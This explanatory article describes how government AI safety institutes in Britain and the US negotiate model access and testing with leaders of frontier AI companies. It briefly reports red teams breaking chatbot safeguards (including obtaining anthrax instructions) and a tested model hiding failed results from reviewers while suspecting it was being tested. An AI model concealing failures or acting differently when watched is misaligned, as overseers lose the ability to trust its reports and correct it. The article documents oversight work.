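# How Government AI Safety Institutes Work with the Leaders of Frontier AI Companies

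## What are government AI safety institutes, and whom do they deal with at AI companies?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence for serious risks, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Britain opened the first one in November 2023, and more than a dozen governments now run similar bodies under various names. Most of these institutes have no legal right to examine companies' models, so they need the agreement of the people who run the companies.

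Frontier AI companies are the few developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments deal most often with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI have also signed testing agreements.

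### Models, weights and safeguards

Every AI model is built around its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and study its internal workings without asking the company. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret and sell access over the internet, so an outside tester normally needs a connection that the company provides and can switch off. Some other developers publish their weights, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so American government testers could assess that model without Z.ai's permission.

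Safeguards are the measures a company adds to a model to stop it from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests and adding a filter that blocks suspicious questions. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article, describes how testers at the British institute probed a chatbot's safeguards. Four experts asked the chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it declined. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions.

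Institutes most want to test a model before the company releases it, while there is still time to fix what the testers find. This is called pre-deployment testing. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports that in 2025 the British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release.

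Institutes and companies often set out such arrangements in a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of how they intend to cooperate. It usually isn't legally binding, so neither side can sue if the other stops cooperating. The British institute has a memorandum with Google DeepMind covering research.

### What the institutes do, and what they leave to others

Ilott and Leung, then the British institute's director and chief technology officer, give the fullest plain account of the testing in *Our First Year*, written for the institute's first anniversary. Automated benchmarks give a quick measure of a model's abilities using hundreds of questions. In red-teaming, which takes longer, specialists in a particular threat play the attacker and work through realistic scenarios. The institute also runs human uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials. Novices or computer science undergraduates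 attempt a potentially harmful task with an AI system, and researchers measure whether the system improves their performance. Ilott and Leung stressed that no single test settles whether a model is dangerous.

The institute evaluated 16 models in that first year. The British science department's annual report put the running total at more than 30 (DSIT, 2026). Besides testing models, the institute's researchers study how to oversee AI systems that may not behave as intended, give grants to outside scientists, and publish software. This software includes Inspect, a testing platform that other governments and some AI developers use.

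The tests do not amount to a licence. Ilott and Leung wrote that they "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that the institute never endorses the safety of a particular model. The developer remains responsible for safety. The institute cannot fine a company or order it to delay a launch, and it keeps some results private because they contain sensitive material. ABC News drew a comparison with the car industry in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). American road safety officials crash cars into walls, publish the data and prescribe national standards. An AI safety institute similarly tests models, with the developer's consent, but usually has no power to prescribe anything.

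It is less clear how much the testers can see inside the companies. The AI Security Institute says publicly that its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. Both may be true if companies discuss their methods in general terms and withhold the details, but an outsider cannot tell how useful the access is.

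Institutes also advise their own governments, so an institute without powers over companies can still influence people who have them. In November 2026 the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI, and he asked them to publish the letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* by de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

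### The British institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no separate legal existence. In late 2024, Ilott and Leung reported that the government planned to establish it in statute, and called this a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, found that AISI still had no legal power to make companies share models and relied on their goodwill.

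AISI's leadership changed during 2026. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in the spring; by November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were signing letters as directors. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped found the institute, is chair. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, had been both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would leave both full-time posts at the end of September and become vice-chair. Between them, the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

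AISI has more than 100 technical staff, as well as people in policy and operations. Below the senior leaders, pay reaches £145,000 a year. That is a good salary for the civil service but low for the companies whose models AISI tests, where some offers run to millions of dollars.

AISI says it receives £66 million per financial year, and it has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. The New York Times reported £360 million in government funding, which must cover several years if the annual figure is right. AISI may also receive part of another £500 million that the latest Budget set aside for purposes including frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the government has not said how much.

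### The American centre

The United States created its AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. Its assessments and most of its agreements with companies still use the acronym CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has long written technical standards that companies follow voluntarily.

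NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate. The centre is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on demonstrable ones such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. The centre is also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a duty with no equivalent in AISI's description of its own work.

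ABC News put the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, even though most of the leading companies are American. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, the centre has no statute of its own to protect it if the administration changes its mind.

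CAISI has also lacked settled leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. A month later ABC News cited two former officials who said that staff had recently been asked to report there informally. Company executives have therefore had several different answers in one year about which American official to deal with.

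### The European Union and other countries

The European Union's AI Office is the main exception among safety institutes, which generally rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information that AISI can only request, and the Commission can fine companies that do not comply.

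The EU was nonetheless a founding member of the international network of safety institutes in 2024, along with Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. CEPA says Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes, and The New York Times also lists India. NIST now calls the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Like the British and American institutes, it no longer has "safety" in its name.

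### Who talks to whom

Governments deal with frontier AI companies at several levels, and the people at each level can grant different things.

At the most senior level, a head of government or a minister speaks to a chief executive. This practice goes back at least to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street. On Saturday 28 November 2026, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, and was due to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he pressed both men on what their own research was showing, how much the pace worried them and what governments should do. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's independent evaluations. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

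A chief executive can usually settle the most important questions for a company, including when a model comes out, whether a government sees it first, how many staff work on safety, and what the company discloses when something goes wrong. But chief executives answer to boards, and some companies' safety policies give named officers or committees a part in release decisions. Hassabis also runs a laboratory inside a much larger corporation, whose leaders may have their own view of a launch date.

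One level down, an institute's director or chair deals with senior executives, typically those in charge of safety, security, policy or legal affairs. They have to turn a general promise into terms that specify which version of the model the testers will see, for how long, under what confidentiality, and what they may publish. AISI has reached agreements of this kind with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Senior executives can commit their own departments' time and share information within their remit, but anything that would change a launch date probably has to go back to the chief executive. Several of AISI's leaders used to work at these companies,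 and CEPA credits such hiring with building trust.

Executive engagement means dealings with the people who run a company. It excludes routine contact with policy staff, who represent the company to governments but seldom control its models or schedule.

Researchers at the institutes and the companies do most of the daily work together. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at AISI, told The New York Times that after his group breaks a company's safeguards, it passes on the results, and the company's staff "try to fix it, report something back to us". His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Company safety researchers can explain how a safeguard works, repair it and submit it for another test. They can warn their superiors that the repair is not ready, but they normally cannot postpone the release themselves.

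## How do governments and safety institutes first reach chief executives?

British prime ministers have twice approached the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind directly and left a public record detailed enough to follow. Rishi Sunak, who wanted access to models, met them at Downing Street in May 2023, six months before Britain opened its safety institute. Andy Burnham spoke to two of them in November 2026, when the institute had been testing AI models for three years. He mostly wanted to know what they were seeing, and he also sought support for an international agreement.

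### Downing Street, May 2023

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met Sunak and his officials at Downing Street on 24 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of the meeting, and relies partly on two people who knew what had happened there. They first talked politely about what AI could do for the British economy. Then Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration that compared the danger from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to an AI safety summit that Britain was planning for November, and got each of them to agree to let his government examine their newest models before release.

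TIME doesn't name the declaration, but its description fits a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it. But the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is dated 30 May, six days after the meeting where the question was reportedly asked. The centre verified signatures by email or personal contact, so it must have started collecting them earlier, and Sunak may have heard about the statement before it came out. Or TIME's sources may have later confused the meeting with the following week's headlines. Either way, the subject did come up, since the official record of the 24 May meeting lists "existential threats" among the topics discussed.

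That record is the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by Sunak and the executives. They had also discussed voluntary safety measures that the companies were considering, and ways for countries to cooperate on regulation. The executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with an initial £100 million. The statement links this promise mainly to better public services and adds that the taskforce will develop approaches to AI safety. It does not mention a summit or officials testing models before release, the two results of the meeting that turned out to matter most.

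The summit and the promise of access both came within three weeks. On 7 June the UK Government announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety, just before Sunak met President Biden at the White House. On 12 June, Sunak said in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that the three companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

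Officials had negotiated that wording with the companies, according to TIME, which may be why the May statement left it out. The executives had agreed in person, but their companies had not yet settled on wording that Sunak could announce. The final wording was still vague. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies had pledged to share, and officials spent the following months bargaining over it.

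### From the promise to an institute

Sunak's government had set up the task force a month before the meeting, modelling it on the unit that ran Britain's COVID-19 vaccine programme, so it already had a team in place when the executives agreed to early access. Officials did not first have to settle which department would do the testing or who would pay for it.

The government set the summit for 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, which gave both sides a deadline. It invited other governments and outside researchers as well as the companies. A week before the summit, in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak quoted the extinction statement word for word and warned that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He was now publicly giving the same warnings he had questioned the executives about in private five months earlier.

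In November he turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute. According to TIME, Britain was the first country to reach such an access agreement with the leading companies. The American institute signed its own pre-deployment testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, fifteen months after the Downing Street meeting.

Sunak's personal interest seems to have mattered a good deal. An official committee later reviewed his plan to become a senior adviser to Anthropic, and in the UK Government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* it called him the "driving force" behind the summit. A prime minister less interested in the subject might have kept the conversation on economic growth, where it had started.

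### The executives speak first, September 2026

Three years later, the executives were already familiar with the subject of risk. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. Similar warnings from other employees followed and led the news for a week. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, attributes part of the warnings' effect to recent reports of AI agents acting out of control and to people's own experience of using agents.

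Altman responded first, telling Fortune's editor-in-chief on Friday 11 September that OpenAI favoured coordinating an industry-wide slowdown with its rivals and hinting that talks were already under way. The next day, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman agreed with it within hours, and Elon Musk backed its direction. Hassabis wrote that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

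ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's plan. Companies would give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, so that they could watch safety work much as an employee would. The companies would also agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with help from the US and other democratic governments. Amodei then listed possible agreements with rival states such as China. The easiest would ban narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves without people directing the work.

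Very little of this was immediately binding. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. The rest depended on competitors and governments, and Amodei thought some forms of cooperation would need an exemption from American competition law. He preferred METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for the on-site work, so even the commitment Anthropic could carry out alone did not necessarily give a government institute anything new.

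There were also reasons to doubt that the executives would act on their words. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei later disclosed that his company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks, so the call for a slowdown had some effect inside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, saw self-interest in the proposals, arguing that large companies can absorb the cost of such rules but makers of small models cannot.

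Whatever the motives behind them, the September statements were useful to a government that wanted to approach these companies, because an executive who has publicly asked for oversight can't easily refuse to discuss it with a prime minister.

### Three days in November 2026

Burnham became prime minister in July, and in September he said that AI would top the agenda of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. On 28 November he asked Amodei and Hassabis about their research and the pace of progress. The Prime Minister's Office published his questions but not their answers.

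The next day AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. They wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go. Their central judgement was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes them as saying there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

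Faisal gives figures that help explain the concern. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its AI research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. An institute that cannot see a company's internal records has little besides such self-reported figures to judge how fast AI is speeding up AI research. But AISI can measure a model's behaviour itself. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it found that the model hid failed results from reviewers and, in 85% of runs, suspected that it was being tested.

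On Monday 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who took part, published a transcript, Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham read out two passages of the letter and then proposed four guardrails for an international agreement:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
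- **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- **AI for good:** the technology serves purposes such as science and medicine, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham told the MPs that the independent experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". His office left that phrase out of its written summary. The idea resembles the one Amodei had put forward in September, but Burnham did not credit him. Byrne pointed out that the principles also echoed a report he and his colleagues had published two weeks earlier, so by late November the proposal had several possible sources.

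The Straits Times, in a Reuters report of the hearing, attributed to AISI the claim that the prospect of self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says this himself after reading the first passage, in which the directors' wording was more cautious.

Burnham was much vaguer about the executives' views. Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, and mentioned that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to "the leading players in the labs, including Anthropic", and that "some in that world" thought "intervention is needed". He said even they were becoming worried that development was accelerating without guardrails. He didn't tell the MPs which companies had accepted which principle.

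Burnham's description of the mood was fair, judging by what the executives published that same Monday. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Hassabis endorsed the call for a global pact and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Amodei published a second essay and suggested that the US Congress require independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and that the government have authority to block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Only Hassabis's statement was a direct response to Burnham, and the timing may owe as much to the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, which fell on the same day.

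### How the two approaches differed

| | May 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the approach | Sunak, at a joint meeting in Downing Street | Burnham, in direct conversations |
| Who took part for the companies | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Amodei and Hassabis, with Altman to follow |
| What the government offered | A place at the first AI safety summit and a funded task force to work with | AISI's independent evaluations |
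| What it asked for | Access to models before release | Information about research and risks, openness, and views on what governments should do |
| What it put on record | A joint statement without the summit or the access promise | The prime minister's questions, AISI's letter and his evidence to MPs, but not the executives' answers |

Sunak made a request that an executive could grant on the spot. Burnham asked open-ended questions, which naturally invite opinions. He had less need than Sunak to ask for access in principle, since AISI already had agreements with all three companies. He could have asked for something more specific, such as earlier tests of models that the companies use only internally. Perhaps he did, but nothing his office published shows it.

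Other meetings in 2026 suggest that getting executives to attend is easier than getting commitments from them. In June, Amodei and Hassabis joined Trump and other leaders for a closed-door lunch at the G7 summit and proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports no binding outcome. In September, King Charles hosted AI leaders in Scotland and warned them of existential dangers. Stan (2026), in *We will not lose control of our destiny*, reports that this gathering also ended without commitments. At the Downing Street meeting, by contrast, the government had a narrow request and a team ready to act on the answer. But these are only a handful of cases, and circumstances had also changed. In 2023, governments had barely begun to write rules for these companies, which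 gave executives a strong reason to be helpful.

Governments also have to decide whom to invite. President Biden held a meeting with AI chief executives too, and the White House list of participants includes Altman and Amodei, as well as Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who was not at the Downing Street meeting. For Google, the list has Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of the whole company, whereas Sunak had met Hassabis. Pichai had the final say over the company's products, though Hassabis could speak with more authority about the research.

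### What a prime minister adds, and what an institute adds

A prime minister can get a chief executive's attention at short notice, even on a Saturday, and speaks for the whole government. Sunak could offer seats at an international summit because he was hosting it. Burnham could promise to raise the subject at the G20, and he announced a new cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. The head of a testing institute can't offer any of this, and a chief executive can reasonably pass that person's letter to the policy department.

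Prime ministers are less good at detail. TIME reports that after Sunak announced the access promise, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what it meant. Technical staff can fill in such details and help a prime minister ask better questions. A chief executive can answer "How concerned are you?" in general terms, but will find it harder to deflect a question about why a particular model hid its failed results from reviewers. Only someone who has seen the test can suggest that question.

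It isn't clear how much of this help Burnham had before he spoke to Amodei and Hassabis. The directors' letter came the day after, but his office referred to conversations with AISI "over recent days", so they may well have briefed him in person first.

An institute also lasts longer than a prime minister. Sunak lost office in the summer of 2024, and Burnham is the second prime minister since. The three executives who met Sunak in 2023 all still held senior posts at the same companies in 2026. Without the institute, each new prime minister would have had to start again with executives who remembered the earlier conversations better than the government did. AISI's directors have changed too, so most of the continuity comes from its researchers, agreements and record of past tests. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that Sunak deserved credit for setting up the institute and called it "a global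 asset".

The two levels can support each other when a working relationship runs into trouble. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from AISI, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned Burnham about it in the Commons. Two months later, Burnham offered the companies AISI's evaluations, giving a prime minister's support to work that the institute could not insist on doing.

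## How does a chief executive's promise become working access?

When Sunak announced in June 2023 that three AI companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, nobody had decided what a government tester would actually receive. The two sides still had to agree on the technical form of the access and on rules for security and confidentiality. They also needed people to arrange each test and enough time to run it before a launch. After each test, the testers would have to report to the company, and someone would have to decide what to publish.

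A chief executive can agree to the general idea in one meeting. In Britain, working out the rest took most of a year.

### The argument over model weights

"Early access" suggests that testers see a model before the public does, while "priority access" could mean only that they are first in line, perhaps on the day of release. Neither term specifies whether testers get the model itself or just a connection to it.

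TIME describes three forms the access could have taken. The companies might hand over their models' weights, or put the models on government computers secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets or biological weapons. Or they might send a link to a model running on their own machines, where company staff could watch the tests.

The government asked for the weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting their systems against theft. They also worried that if they gave their weights to Britain, they would find it harder to refuse other governments, including undemocratic ones. Relations became strained in the weeks after Sunak's speech. Officials then realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and they dropped the request. They conceded in private that they should never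 have made it.

The refusal to share the weights probably did Britain little harm at first, because the government was unlikely to have made much use of them that summer. Ian Hogarth, who arrived in June 2023 to lead the new task force, recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the science department then had a single AI researcher. Studying a model's weights takes specialist staff and powerful computers, and TIME found that the institute still lacked the expertise and equipment for it in January 2025.

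The episode convinced officials that keeping the companies friendly was far more important than winning an argument with them, because the companies could withdraw the access the institute's work depended on. But Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that it would "ask again, more intensely" for weights if it needed them.

### The compromise on logs

Once the government had settled for a connection to the companies' own computers, it had to worry about the companies watching its tests, because a company that runs a model can record every question and answer. Some researchers feared that if staff could read the institute's questions, they might adjust a model to pass those particular tests while it stayed dangerous in other ways. This could even happen by accident, if recorded test questions ended up in the next model's training data.

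In a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the institute's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

The companies gave up some control over their own systems. Logs help a company notice when someone is using an account to extract dangerous information. Without logs for the testers' accounts, the companies had to trust the government to supervise its own staff. They also could not see directly how the testers got past a safeguard, and would learn only what the institute chose to tell them.

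The government gave up more. It could not run its own copy of the model, and its testers could not ask the questions closest to its national security concerns. It also had to take the promise about logs largely on trust, because the companies ran the servers.

Irving described how the testers worked around the ban on classified material. "Instead of asking about a dangerous virus, you can ask about some harmless virus," he told TIME. If a model can design advanced experiments for the harmless virus, he argued, it can do so for the dangerous one. This is a reasonable way to measure general laboratory skill, but it is less informative about safeguards, which may block questions about a dangerous virus and allow them about a harmless one. The results could also overstate the danger if a developer has removed material about the worst pathogens from the training data.

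### What each kind of access can show

Chat-style access lets evaluators run benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies over a remote connection. It also lets them test agents that use web browsers and external databases, and the AI Safety Institute included such tests in its plans in early 2024.

The results depend heavily on which version of the model the company provides. The customer version refuses many dangerous requests, so a low score may mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it declined to answer. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. This lets evaluators measure the model's underlying ability, which matters because a determined attacker may later get past the safeguards.

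Remote testing is much better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. When a model fails a task, the testers may not have found the right prompt. When it behaves well, it may have recognised the test. This second problem is growing, and AISI has found one model whose output mentioned that suspicion in most runs. Irving said in 2025 that the science of evaluations was too weak to rule out all risks with confidence. He thought that, with the access AISI then had, some of the experiments needed for greater confidence could take place only inside the companies.

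Many of those experiments require the model's weights. Researchers who have them can examine the model's internal activity and compare it with what the model writes. They can retrain the model slightly to see whether a hidden ability emerges or how easily someone could remove its safeguards. They can also run it on a classified network without the company watching. A company can allow some of this without handing over the weights, by letting testers retrain a model on the company's systems or work at its offices. The choice is therefore less stark than it seemed in 2023, though the company can still end such an arrangement at any time.

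Reasoning models make an intermediate form of access possible. They write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and a company can show this text to an institute while hiding it from ordinary users. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists monitoring this reasoning among the subjects that Google DeepMind and AISI will study together. The text can reveal a plan that doesn't appear in the final answer, but testers can't assume that it is a complete record of how the model reached that answer.

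Information about training helps testers interpret their results. If they know what data the developer used, they can check whether the model had already seen their test questions. The company's own test results can point them to weaknesses, and details of the safeguards help them look for gaps and check the company's public claims. Companies hesitate to share this information because competitors could steal it and attackers could exploit it. If AISI gets no details of how companies train the top models, as the New York Times reported, it can measure what a finished model does but often has to guess why.

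### From agreed terms to a finished test

After the terms are agreed, someone at the company still has to create the testers' accounts, confirm which version of the model they are using, and respond when the connection fails. The institute needs a contact person too, especially if its testers stay anonymous. In the United States, NIST's centre is industry's main point of contact. It brings in evaluators from across government and collects their feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. A company should therefore be able to arrange a test with one office, even when several agencies want to take part.

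Outside evaluators of frontier models have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days, and some have had less than a week. In a few days, a team can run automated tests it has already built. With several weeks, it can design new tests for abilities it did not expect, or run a human uplift study. Companies have a reason to keep the testing period short if it is holding up a launch. Starting earlier gives testers more time, but the company may still be changing the model, so they may test a version that customers never use.

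When the test ends, the institute reports its findings to the company, which decides what to fix. The public may see much less. According to the trade association techUK (2024), the institute's early publication rules said it would keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could manipulate the tests, and publish selected results without proprietary, sensitive or national security information.

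Each restriction has a good reason. Publishing a method for breaking a safeguard would help attackers, and a company that expects its trade secrets to be published will share less. But the restrictions also make it hard for outsiders to judge a test. TIME found that AISI often disclosed neither its results nor whether a company had acted on them.

### What access had produced by the end of 2024

The institute tested its first unreleased model within about nine months of Sunak's speech. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 11 countries and the leading companies, this time including Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. By May 2024, Hogarth reported, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested a frontier model before its release. The chancellor had already mentioned that test in the Budget early in the year. Hogarth did not name the model, but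 it may have been Google's Gemini Ultra, which three people told TIME the institute had tested before launch.

The institute evaluated at least three of the 16 models it tested in its first year before their release. The three known are Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one from each of the companies whose leaders had met Sunak. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the institute's tests of their models in documents that accompanied the launches.

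The total of 16 is a poor measure of what the access promise achieved. Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute also regularly tested publicly available models, which required no special arrangement. In April 2024, for example, it tested public models and found that even basic techniques could defeat their safeguards. The three early tests are better evidence that the promise worked, although there may have been others that nobody disclosed.

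Little is known about the results of these tests. Two of TIME's sources said that the Gemini Ultra test turned up no significant risks that were not already known. In joint British and American tests, however, a version of Claude did better on software engineering tasks that could help speed up AI research than any model the two institutes had previously tested, and testers could "routinely" get around its safeguards. TIME concluded in January 2025 that AISI had yet to prove that it could use its testing to make AI systems safer.

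### What the written agreements contain

Britain negotiated its first access arrangements before it published any memorandum with a company. Since August 2024, the British and American governments have announced several written agreements. Britain has published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in full. The terms below for the American agreements and AISI's partnership with Microsoft come from official announcements, which give less detail.

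| Agreement | Who signed | What it covers | What it leaves vague | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Announcement names no signatories | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research; feedback to the companies | Which models count as major; form and length of access | No |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Peter Kyle, technology secretary; Dario Amodei | Continued research with AISI on capabilities and security risks | Whether AISI gets models, and when | No |
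| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Peter Kyle; Sam Altman | Work on capabilities, risks and safeguards, possibly with a new information-sharing programme | Whether the programme will happen; whether AISI gets models | No |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Liz Kendall, technology secretary; Demis Hassabis | "Priority technical access" to frontier models; exchange of information; joint research | Whether access comes before release; its form and length | No |
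| US centre with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Announcement names no signatories | Tests before and after release; research; testing in classified settings | Length of tests; where the models run; what the centre publishes | Announcement mentions no legal obligation |
| AISI with Microsoft, May 2026 | Announcement names no signatories | Research on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots affect users in sensitive situations | Whether AISI gets unreleased models | Announcement does not say |

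The American agreements of 2024 are the clearest about timing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. But the agreements are not legally binding, as *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) pointed out. Altman publicly welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models", according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Taken literally, his statement is broader than NIST's announcement because it isn't limited to major models.

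MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that by May 2026 the Trump administration had renegotiated those two agreements to reflect its own priorities. The emphasis had moved from safety research to national security, and one stated purpose was now to help the government understand international competition in AI. In practice, though, the newer agreements seem stronger. They support testing in classified environments, so American evaluators may be able to ask directly the questions that British testers had to disguise in 2023. NIST did not explain whether companies send their model weights to government computers for this testing or provide a secure connection.

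NIST also announced that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Like the British total, the figure doesn't show how many evaluations took place before release or how long the evaluators had.

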